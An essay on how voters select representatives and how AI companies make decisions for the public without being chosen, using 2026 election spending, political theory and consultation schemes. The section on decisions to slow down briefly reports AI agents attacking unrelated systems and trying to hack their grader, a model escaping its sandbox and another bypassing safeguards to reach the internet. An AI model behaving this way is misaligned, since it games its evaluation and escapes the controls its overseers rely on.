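Few voters will ever watch a committee question a minister about adoption targets, but they can elect someone who would ask the questions they would ask. This is control by selection. A representative chosen this way is gyroscopic, meaning that she follows the convictions she already held when voters chose her.

### How selection works

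Voters look for a candidate whose aims match their own, judging by evidence such as her past votes, her old job or the people who endorse her. They elect her and then mostly leave her alone, since she will pursue those aims for her own reasons. In exchange, they expect her to explain herself to them, but not to obey them. Mansbridge thinks this arrangement suits both narrative accountability, in which the representative explains herself to voters, and deliberative accountability, in which she and the voters explain themselves to each other.

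If a representative's explanations convince voters that she doesn't share their aims, they elect someone else. They do this to get a better match for the next term, not to carry out a threat, though from outside it looks just like a sanction. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1999 that voters who think candidates differ even slightly in aims or ability will vote mainly to choose a good representative for the next term. An incumbent with a bad record then loses votes only because the record suggests that she would do badly again.

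Mansbridge argues that selection works better than sanctions when a representative will face decisions nobody can predict, when her work is hard to monitor, and when she needs flexibility. Sanctions suit a mayor who has to keep the streets clean, because everyone can see whether she did. AI policy meets all three conditions for selection. Members of Congress elected in 2024 could not have promised how they would vote on the Sanders and Casar bill, which did not exist until 2026, and few constituents can tell whether a member asked good questions in a closed briefing on AI security.

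In the early 1960s, political scientists described selection as one of two ways constituents control their representatives. After the 1970s most turned to the other, sanctions, although Mansbridge thinks selection often predicts behaviour better. She accepts that the two are always mixed in practice, since even a representative with firm convictions usually wants to keep her job.

Mansbridge counts the trustee as one kind of gyroscopic representative, but other kinds can vote differently from a trustee on the same evidence. Suppose a district elects a former nurse who campaigned on the conviction that people, never machines, should decide who gets treatment. In office she sees good evidence that an AI system for allocating donated organs would save several hundred lives a year. A trustee would ask what is best for the whole population and, if persuaded by the evidence, vote for the system.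 The nurse votes against it because her conviction was about who should decide, not who decides more accurately. If she had objected to machines only because she thought they made more mistakes, she would have voted for the system on the same evidence.

The nurse can defend her vote by saying that her district knew what she believed and picked her for it, whereas the trustee appeals to her own good judgment. The nurse's defence is only as good as the information voters had, so she would have no defence if she had hidden her views during the campaign.

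### What a signal is worth

Suppose that a third of candidates share the voters' aims on AI, and that public signals of those aims are right 80 per cent of the time. Out of 300 candidates, 100 share the aims, and 80 of these signal agreement. Of the 200 who do not share them, 40 signal agreement anyway. That makes 120 candidates who signal agreement, of whom 80 share the voters' aims, so the probability is two thirds:

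(1/3 × 0.8) ÷ (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 2/3

A voter who ignored the signals would have a one-in-three chance of picking someone who shares her aims. Paying attention to them doubles that chance to two in three. If the signals were right only 60 per cent of the time, paying attention would give her a 43 per cent chance.

Voters also need such a candidate on the ballot. In a race between two candidates drawn at random from this pool, there is a 36 per cent chance that neither signals agreement. If voters choose a candidate who signals agreement whenever there is one, the winner shares their aims only 47 per cent of the time. Perfectly accurate signals would raise this to just 56 per cent, because in four races out of nine neither candidate shares the voters' aims. Recruiting more candidates can help more than improving the signals. With four candidates and the original signals, the winner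 shares the voters' aims 59 per cent of the time.

On most subjects voters can correct their mistakes. Suppose they always find a candidate who signals agreement, learn her real aims during her term, and replace her if those aims differ from theirs. The chance that their representative shares their aims is then two thirds in the first term, eight ninths in the second and 26 in 27 in the third. This improvement doesn't help if the lasting decision comes in the first term. If a president chosen this way committed the country to transformative AI within her first four years, the chance that her aims differed from the voters' would be one in three.

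A legislature is safer than a president because mistakes in different districts partly cancel out. If all 435 US House districts elected someone who signalled agreement, about 290 members would share the voters' aims. But with only two random candidates in each race, the expected number falls to 203, short of the 218 needed for a majority. The mistakes must also be independent, which is doubtful when the same few organisations pay for advertising in dozens of districts.

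### What voters could see in 2026

A candidate's party is the easiest signal for most voters to read, but in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 it was little help on AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used a scorecard that rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), based on votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voting by party therefore meant choosing a view on data centres while learning very little about what the candidate would do about the most powerful models.

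Two networks of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates) put more than $50 million into nearly 50 races, but their television and digital advertisements "largely avoided" AI, according to Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one of their committees, American Mission, as trying to put people in Congress who favour lighter regulation. In effect, the donors were selecting candidates for their views on AI, while the voters who saw the advertisements were judging candidates on something else.

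Two of the winning candidates had clearer positions on AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. Manny Rutinel, who ran for the House in Colorado, had sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill.

On 19 November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) introduced a public tracker of statements by members of Congress on existential risk from AI, because Amram had been unable to find a good one. By Amram's count, 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress had made statements that took catastrophic risk seriously. Anthropic's Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. Members who made such statements could still oppose every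 bill that would reduce the risk.

### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two opposed networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

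The table gives results for some of the races that these groups and smaller ones targeted. The figures for New York and South Carolina are from Stan, and the rest are from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
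| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
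| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Bores co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI developers, but his defeat is less of a warning to people who want to regulate the industry than it first appears. His supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores without changing the views of the person who won the seat.

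In the November midterms, candidates' party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI dispute spent money to support them. Most Republicans in close races lost, whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress.

By late October, Sledge found, the committees had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where it cannot have changed who won. White thinks cryptocurrency donors, who do the same, aim to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their win rate. Such spending is meant to influence members after they are elected, so it works only on those who respond to rewards.

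### Whether AI changed votes

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI drove the vote of 1 per cent, the lowest of all the options in his survey. These results are probably compatible, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason, and someone angry about data centres may have been thinking of her electricity bill rather than AI.

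Neither figure shows how many people would have voted differently if the candidates had held other views. CBS News reports that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but also that most Republicans opposed having one nearby and still voted overwhelmingly for their party. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts say only that Republican ties to the AI industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses. Their August survey measured opposition to data centres, not its effect on votes.

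Newsweek's evidence has a similar problem. Thirteen of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. That would be stronger evidence if boosters were rare among the Republicans who kept their seats, but the party as a whole leaned towards boosting data centres. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing similar districts with and without a planned data centre, or by showing advertisements about AI to a random half of voters.

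The governors' races are weak evidence that voters may prefer a settled view to a recent one. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached but lost. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, made the same move and won, so the swing to the Democrats explains both results at least as well. Both governors behaved like anticipatory representatives, who try to guess what voters will want by polling day.

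### Why convictions help under pressure

The main argument for electing people with firm convictions on AI is that a representative who doesn't change her conduct for fear of her voters is unlikely to change it for a lobbyist. This matters because the industry can spend so much money against those who oppose it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, stayed defiant when the White House pressed him over his AI bill, and won in June. One victory proves little, but it shows that a legislator can resist such pressure and still win.

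Convictions also help when nearly everyone is frightened. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the House voted 420 to 1 to let the president use force against those responsible. Barbara Lee, whose California district had a long anti-war tradition, cast the only vote against it because she feared the wording would permit endless wars. She received death threats, and the next year her district re-elected her with about 81 per cent of the vote. Presidents of both parties used the authorization for operations in many countries over more than two decades. After a serious attack by an AI system, a legislature might have to decide within days whether to give a security agency lasting control over the most capable models.

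Firmness doesn't help if the conviction is wrong. A member who believes the government should leave AI companies alone will be just as hard to persuade otherwise after a disaster.

### When the evidence changes

Jeannette Rankin, a pacifist, won a House seat in Montana in 1940 after campaigning to keep the United States out of the war. On 8 December 1941, the day after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor, she cast the only vote in Congress against declaring war on Japan. She voted as she had said she would, but many of the people who had elected her no longer wanted her to. She did not run again in 1942.

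AI could put many representatives in the same position. Senators who won full terms in November 2026 will serve until January 2033. If in 2029 researchers find a reliable way to control superintelligence, El-Sayed's case for a ban will be weaker. If by then a rival state is close to building it in secret, a purely national ban may achieve little. Voters in 2026 could not have known which of these situations, if either, their senator would face.

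A defender of selection can answer that voters should choose people for their aims and leave them free to change their minds about the means. Flexibility was one of Mansbridge's reasons for preferring selection. A representative who wants people to stay in control of AI can support a ban one year and a licensing system the next without betraying anyone. But almost every candidate will say she wants people to stay in control. Voters can distinguish candidates much better by whether they promise to ban models above a certain size, though such a promise may be obsolete within two years. So voters have the least accurate signals about the aims that last longest.

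Shorter terms would limit how long a mistaken choice could last. But House members already face voters every two years, and a government can approve many data centres in that time. Recall elections, in which voters can remove an official before her term ends, are rarer than regular elections and often slow. Members of Congress cannot be recalled, and British voters can recall an MP only after certain kinds of misconduct. Opponents of California Governor Gavin Newsom began collecting signatures in June 2020, but the vote, which he won, did not take place until September 2021.

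Both remedies also bring back the sanctions that selection was supposed to make less important. A representative who could lose her seat at any time has good reason to watch the polls, and threats sometimes weaken the motives they are meant to reinforce. In an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

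A duty to explain fits the selection model better because it leaves the representative's motives intact. A candidate who supports a ban on superintelligence could state during the campaign what evidence would change her mind, such as several years of independent tests in which no model escaped its operators' control. If she were elected, her constituents could ask her every year whether that evidence had arrived. She might still refuse to change course, but they would know whether she was following the conviction they had elected her for or only defending an outdated position.

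## AI companies that decide without being chosen

In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, were deciding how fast some of the world's most capable AI models would improve. Congress had still passed no law on the subject. Voters can ask a senator every year whether she still believes what she did when they elected her, but they have no such hold over either man. Both also spoke as if they were acting for far more people than their shareholders.

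### Decisions to slow down

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that judged their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

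Dario Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found.

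Altman replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and he promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expected the shift towards safety to have downsides but be worth it.

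*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay at OpenAI to September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards to reach the internet.

Amodei denied that any such incident caused the delay he announced on 30 November. He wrote that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than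 100 technical staff to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

Delaying an AI system is as much a decision for other people as releasing one. In his September essay, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If he is right and a delay in training postpones the cures by a day, roughly 100,000 people could die who would otherwise have lived. But a delay that lowered the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 80,000 would save as many lives on average. Amodei may well have made the right choice, but a cancer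 patient and a healthy 20-year-old could reasonably disagree about it, and neither had a say.

### Speaking for humanity

People often speak for others who never chose them. The political theorist Michael Saward calls this making a *representative claim*. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), he argues that representation consists largely of such claims, including those made by elected politicians. Each claim has five parts. A *maker* puts forward a *subject*, often himself, as standing for an *object*, a picture of some group. The *referent* is the actual group, including everything the picture leaves out. The *audience* is whoever receives the claim and may accept or reject it. Saward's examples include the singer Bono, who said he represented Africans with no voice and admitted that they had not asked him to.

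On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay. According to Lotz, they wrote that companies must develop AI in a way that protects people's freedom and "humanity's control over its own future", and they proposed limits on how intelligent AI should become. Altman and Brockman are the makers of this claim, and its subject is OpenAI, which they present as a suitable guardian of humanity's control. The object is humanity, portrayed as sharing a single interest in staying in charge. The referent is the more than eight billion actual people, some of whom would give up much of that control in exchange for a cure or a steady income. The likely audience is legislators, investors, journalists and staff, so the claim could succeed even if most people never hear it.

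Not every remark about humanity is a representative claim. "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," Amodei wrote in an essay that Quartz quotes. He is making a prediction about everyone rather than claiming to act for them, though the quoted sentence omits that his own company is one of the few handing over this power.

It is harder to tell whom executives mean by "we". In another passage, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei writes that "we must seek accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", and any reader could feel included. But in his November essay, he uses the word for two different groups in a single sentence. He argues against a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", where "we" presumably means democratic countries, or everyone who lives in them. He then says he believes AI can be built safely, and that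 "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", where "we" means Anthropic. A citizen who agrees with the first part may feel included in the second, although she would have no say in when to stop.

Saward thinks a claim gains legitimacy, and only provisionally, if the people it concerns accept it over time and are free to hear rival claims and reject it. Making the claim does not in itself give anyone a right. Amodei can cite some acceptance, since most Americans polled by AP-NORC in September said AI was developing too fast, but most of the world has no way to reject the claim.

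In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin studies informal political representatives, who speak or act for a group although no election or other formal procedure selected them. Someone becomes one when an audience treats her as speaking for the group, even if the group, or she herself, never agreed to it. For example, a reporter who presents one tenant as the voice of her housing estate gives her an influence she may never have wanted. Salkin thinks such representatives can do a lot of good, especially for groups that formal politics ignores, but that they acquire duties to the group, such as consulting it, being open about what they say in its name and welcoming criticism.

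When Trump gathered technology leaders at the White House to sign the accord on AI, he treated them as speaking for their industry. If officials also relied on these leaders to explain what the public needed, the leaders became informal representatives of the public too, and had a duty to consult the public.

Most of Salkin's representatives, however, try to persuade someone else who has the power to decide. Martin Luther King spoke for the Black bus passengers of Montgomery but did not run the buses, whereas Amodei and Altman can carry out their own advice. An audience can make someone a spokesman by listening to him, but it can't give him a right to decide if it has no such right itself. Defenders of AI companies therefore need another source for that right, and they usually cite the companies' users, the law or the boards that oversee the executives.

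### Consent by use

Most people are free not to use ChatGPT or Claude. Users choose these products every day, while voters choose a government every few years, and a company that loses its users' trust can lose their money within a month. Some customers pay close attention. Reece, a software developer, writes that he has been "all in" on OpenAI's coding tool this year, after what he considered two chaotic years at the company. Some argue that if millions of people make choices like his, a company that keeps growing has their consent.

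Consent normally counts only if it is informed and free. Users know what a chatbot does for them, but not what the company is training next or which warnings its executives have dismissed. Many are also less free than Reece. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, point out that AI systems work together poorly, so switching between them is a nuisance, particularly when a manufacturer has built one into a device. An employee whose firm requires her to use an AI assistant would have to change jobs to withdraw her consent. David Hume objected similarly to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

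Even free and informed consent covers only what a person has agreed to. A woman who pays for help with spreadsheets has agreed to buy that help, but nobody has asked her about the next, much more capable model, which her subscription also helps to fund. If she objects, she can switch to a rival, but the rival is training a more capable model too. She can choose her supplier but has almost no influence on the pace of the industry. Customers' influence depends on how much they spend, so a bank with 10,000 subscriptions has far more influence than she does.

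Consent by use can't cover people who don't use the product, such as a translator who loses her trade because her former clients use it. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing a decision with the public is stronger when it affects third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. The release of a frontier model meets all three conditions. Decisions about the price of a subscription or the tone of a chatbot's voice hardly meet them, so for those a company probably needs only the user's consent.

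### What the law permits

Another defence is that people in a free society need no permission for what the law does not forbid. A baker doesn't ask the town to vote before she opens a shop. Legislators know that AI companies exist and could ban or license their work. If they have chosen not to, the companies are acting within limits set by the public's representatives. This defence has the advantage of leaving the final decision with elected officials.

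Its weakness is that a legislature may fail to act because it approves of what companies are doing, because it hasn't noticed, or because its members can't agree. Congress in 2026 looked more like the last case. The Trump administration did take a position. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and Basu reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Voters had elected both men, so the companies could claim some authorization. But it came only from the executive branch, in a pact without legal force.

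Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies can police themselves even if their leaders mean well. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. The sale raised $81 billion in November, the most on record, according to the Associated Press. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks have those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. If Anthropic's investors in effect pay the evaluators, he sees a parallel with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. If someone else pays the evaluators much less than Anthropic's engineers earn, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

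Karpf wrote this in September, and Amodei's proposals in November answer part of it. Amodei now wants a law that would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Karpf had complained that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. That complaint is harder to apply to a rule that could stop Anthropic's own next model, although a rich company could meet the costs of complying more easily than a new one.

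The comparison with a baker also fits some AI products much better than others. In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine or start up a nuclear reactor until a public body has approved it, because a mistake could hurt many people who had no part in the decision. A recipe app is like the bakery, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is more like the reactor, so the absence of a ban is not enough to justify a company's decision to release it. The company has a stronger claim to decide where legislators have debated frontier models and set conditions for releasing them. In the United States, Lotz notes, the states have led on regulation so far, and Amodei argues that any federal law should leave them free to go further in most areas.

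### Trusts and foundations

Anthropic and OpenAI each have an internal body that is supposed to put the public's interest above profit. Anthropic published the design of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025, on terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and put its business under a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. As set up then, the two worked as follows:

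| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors | The existing directors choose new ones |
| Power over the company | Appoints and removes some directors, in time a majority | Appoints and removes all the directors |
| Power over a model | None directly, only through the directors it appoints | A safety committee can halt a release |
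| Who can check it | A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers | The two attorneys general |

These arrangements do more to secure a trustee's loyalty than an ordinary company's board does. Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to hold a financial stake in the company, and OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore shareholders' profits when deciding on safety. The power to halt a release is also substantial, and few legislatures have given a public agency a similar one.

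But no one outside the companies chose these people to act for the public. Charities also let trustees pick their successors. This seems fine for deciding how to spend the charity's own money, but it is much harder to justify for deciding what happens to everyone else.

It is also uncertain how well such bodies can resist pressure from the people they supervise. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, treat this as proof that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, their money determines its agenda, whatever its governance structure. That is probably too simple, since the directors might have kept more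 support if they had explained their decision. At Anthropic, outsiders can't easily tell whether the trust had any part in the six-week delay. Amodei wrote in the announcement that "we recently decided", which could mean the trust, the board or a few executives.

### The demand for a greenlight

Lazar, a philosopher, and Pascal, a former White House adviser, argue that a democracy must decide whether to "greenlight" artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it discusses guardrails. They define AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. In a democracy, they argue, people should govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. AGI could change their lives more than any earlier invention. Whether it arrives is a choice, and a few people at a few companies are now making it. Lazar and Pascal deny that a board of directors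 could give the greenlight on society's behalf.

They would hold this view even if engineers could make AGI perfectly safe. If a system were better than people at making and enforcing rules, governments, schools and firms would be tempted to hand over one task after another. Eventually people might also ask it to set their priorities, and democracy would end without anyone deciding to end it.

Amodei agrees that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and hopes that slower progress will leave time for public debate. But a say in how people use AI is much less than a say in whether companies build it. He thinks a halt is infeasible because authoritarian states would go ahead anyway. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as a technology that societies have managed to hold back. The comparison is weak, since few companies expected to get rich from cloning and no government feared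 losing a war without it. Lazar and Pascal could still reply that the danger from foreign rivals is another risk for voters to weigh, and that a company competing to build AI is a poor judge of whether the competition can stop.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against bringing the public into more decisions about AI. He says participation takes time and effort that people could spend on other things. It may also be redundant, because democratic institutions already have authority over much of what AI does. If a police force uses AI, for instance, whoever oversees the police can oversee that too. He also considers participation the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. When a welfare system wrongly rejects claims from a small minority, a vote of the whole population may not help them, but a right of appeal would.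 Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic than ask citizens to take part in more decisions.

Himmelreich's position is closer to Lazar and Pascal's than the titles suggest. They accept that people can govern through representatives, so an act of parliament could count as a greenlight and would take very little of citizens' time. Himmelreich is not defending rule by companies. They disagree mainly about whether existing institutions are good enough. Himmelreich is more convincing on AI in public services, where ministers and courts already have clear authority. His claim of redundancy is less convincing for the training of frontier models in the United States, where the institutions with the authority to decide have mostly left it to the companies.

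### When companies ask the public

Several AI companies have consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the adult population, to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants could propose rules online or vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did about as well on language and math tests. Ovadya and colleagues note that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released.

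The same year, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 that applied, $100,000 each to test ways for the public to set rules for AI. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules afterwards.

Meta's Community Forums gave people the most help in forming an opinion. In the 2023 forum on generative AI, which Meta ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing materials, talked in small groups by video and questioned experts. They answered the same survey before and after, so that the organisers could measure any change in opinion.

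To compare such exercises, Ovadya and colleagues devised a scale of Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It measures how much power a company or government has handed over. Applied to the release of a new model, it would look like this:

| Level | What the public does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The company asks a panel of citizens and makes what it likes of the answer |
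| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company has to do what the panel decides |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | A panel meets whenever a model passes a set threshold |
| L5 | Governs the process | Democratic bodies also decide when and how panels meet |

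They place Meta's forums at L1 and say Anthropic's exercise was arguably there too, but they do not grade OpenAI's programme. Its 2025 survey fits L1, but its ten grants are closer to L0, because the teams were testing methods and no decision depended on their results. None of the three companies had to act on what the public told it.

A high level isn't always better, because a binding vote by unrepresentative or badly informed participants commits the company to a poor decision. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 because its rulings on individual disputed posts on Meta's platforms bind the company. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and the board's advice on general policy is only L1.

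The subject of the consultation matters more than the level. All these exercises concerned how AI should behave, and none asked whether a company should build or release a model. A company could let the public write every rule for its chatbot and still be at L0 on whether to train the next one. As far as their leaders' accounts show, Anthropic and OpenAI were at L0 when they slowed their training in 2026. Lazar and Pascal object that whoever invites "democratic inputs" still controls the agenda and decides where to accept them. Ovadya and colleagues answer that companies know more about their systems than governments do and can act faster, and that organisations need practice before they can safely share more power. That practice would be more convincing if a company began with one decision that it cared about and that could go against it.

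### Ten careful companies

A company that let the public veto its next model would also have to worry about competitors that gave the public no veto. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can alone take an action that affects everyone, the member most optimistic about it decides for the rest, even if every member is careful and wants the best for everyone.

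Suppose that a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that ten companies could each release one. Each judges the matter independently and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

To reduce the danger from 40 to 5 per cent, each company would have to be about ten times as careful, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of making the mistake. If one company permanently stopped building such models, the danger would fall only to 37 per cent. So Anthropic can reduce the danger only slightly through its own restraint unless others copy it.

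Amodei thinks AI companies push each other to adopt safety practices, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman made his promise on evaluators within hours of Anthropic's, which supports Amodei's view. But giving evaluators a desk costs a company much less than holding back a finished product while a rival sells one.

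The calculation assumes that the companies make their mistakes independently, which is not quite true because they hire one another's staff and read the same research. If they always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 5 per cent, so the true figure is probably between that and the calculated one. Competition could raise it, since each company has more reason to go ahead if it expects another to. The companies also face the same choice with every generation of models.

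Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that each member of such a group act as the whole group would, for instance by going ahead only if most members would do the same. In the example, if a company could release the model only when at least one other had independently reached the same judgment, the risk would fall from 40 to 9 per cent. If six of the ten had to agree, the risk would be about 3 in a million. Requiring all ten to agree would be a mistake, however, because if the model were beneficial and each company had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the group would block it 40 per cent of the time.

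Companies can't simply agree on such a rule, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies can discuss safety, and wrote that governments need only permit the talks, not take part in them. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting such individual exemptions in 2004. A waiver could weaken the unilateralist's curse, but it would also give a handful of executives joint control over the pace of AI that none of them has alone. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether an agreement protects the public or the companies' profits. A legislature could reduce that danger if it required an official to attend the talks, made the companies publish whatever they agreed, and let the waiver expire after a year unless legislators voted to renew it.

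## Referendums on technology

Legislators could put such a waiver to a referendum instead of voting on it themselves. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought law was rightful only if the people voted on it directly. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argued that nobody can represent a people's will, and that the English, who believed they were free, were free only while electing members of Parliament.

Defenders of referendums rarely go that far today. They usually argue that a referendum authorizes a single decision, while an election authorizes someone to make thousands. A voter who agrees with no candidate on everything can still vote for what she wants on each question. People on the losing side also have less reason to complain than if a minister had decided, because their votes counted as much as anyone's.

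Voters in a referendum can answer only the question put to them. Someone else must write that question and decide who may vote, how large a majority the proposal needs, and whether the government must obey the result. Whoever makes these choices acts for the public and needs authorization as much as a legislator does.

### Choices made before anyone votes

In Austria, the majority in parliament decides whether to hold a referendum on an ordinary law, as Forum Politische Bildung's *Volksabstimmung Zwentendorf* (1998) explains, so a government can call one when it expects to win or wants to share the blame. Swiss citizens can force a vote themselves, with 50,000 signatures to challenge a law that parliament has passed or 100,000 to propose a constitutional change. The United States holds no national referendums, but MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts 23 states where citizens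 can put measures on the ballot.

The wording of a referendum question can favour one side. In 2012 Scotland's government proposed to ask voters, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission, Britain's elections regulator, tested the question and advised dropping "Do you agree that", because it made yes look like the expected answer. The government accepted the advice.

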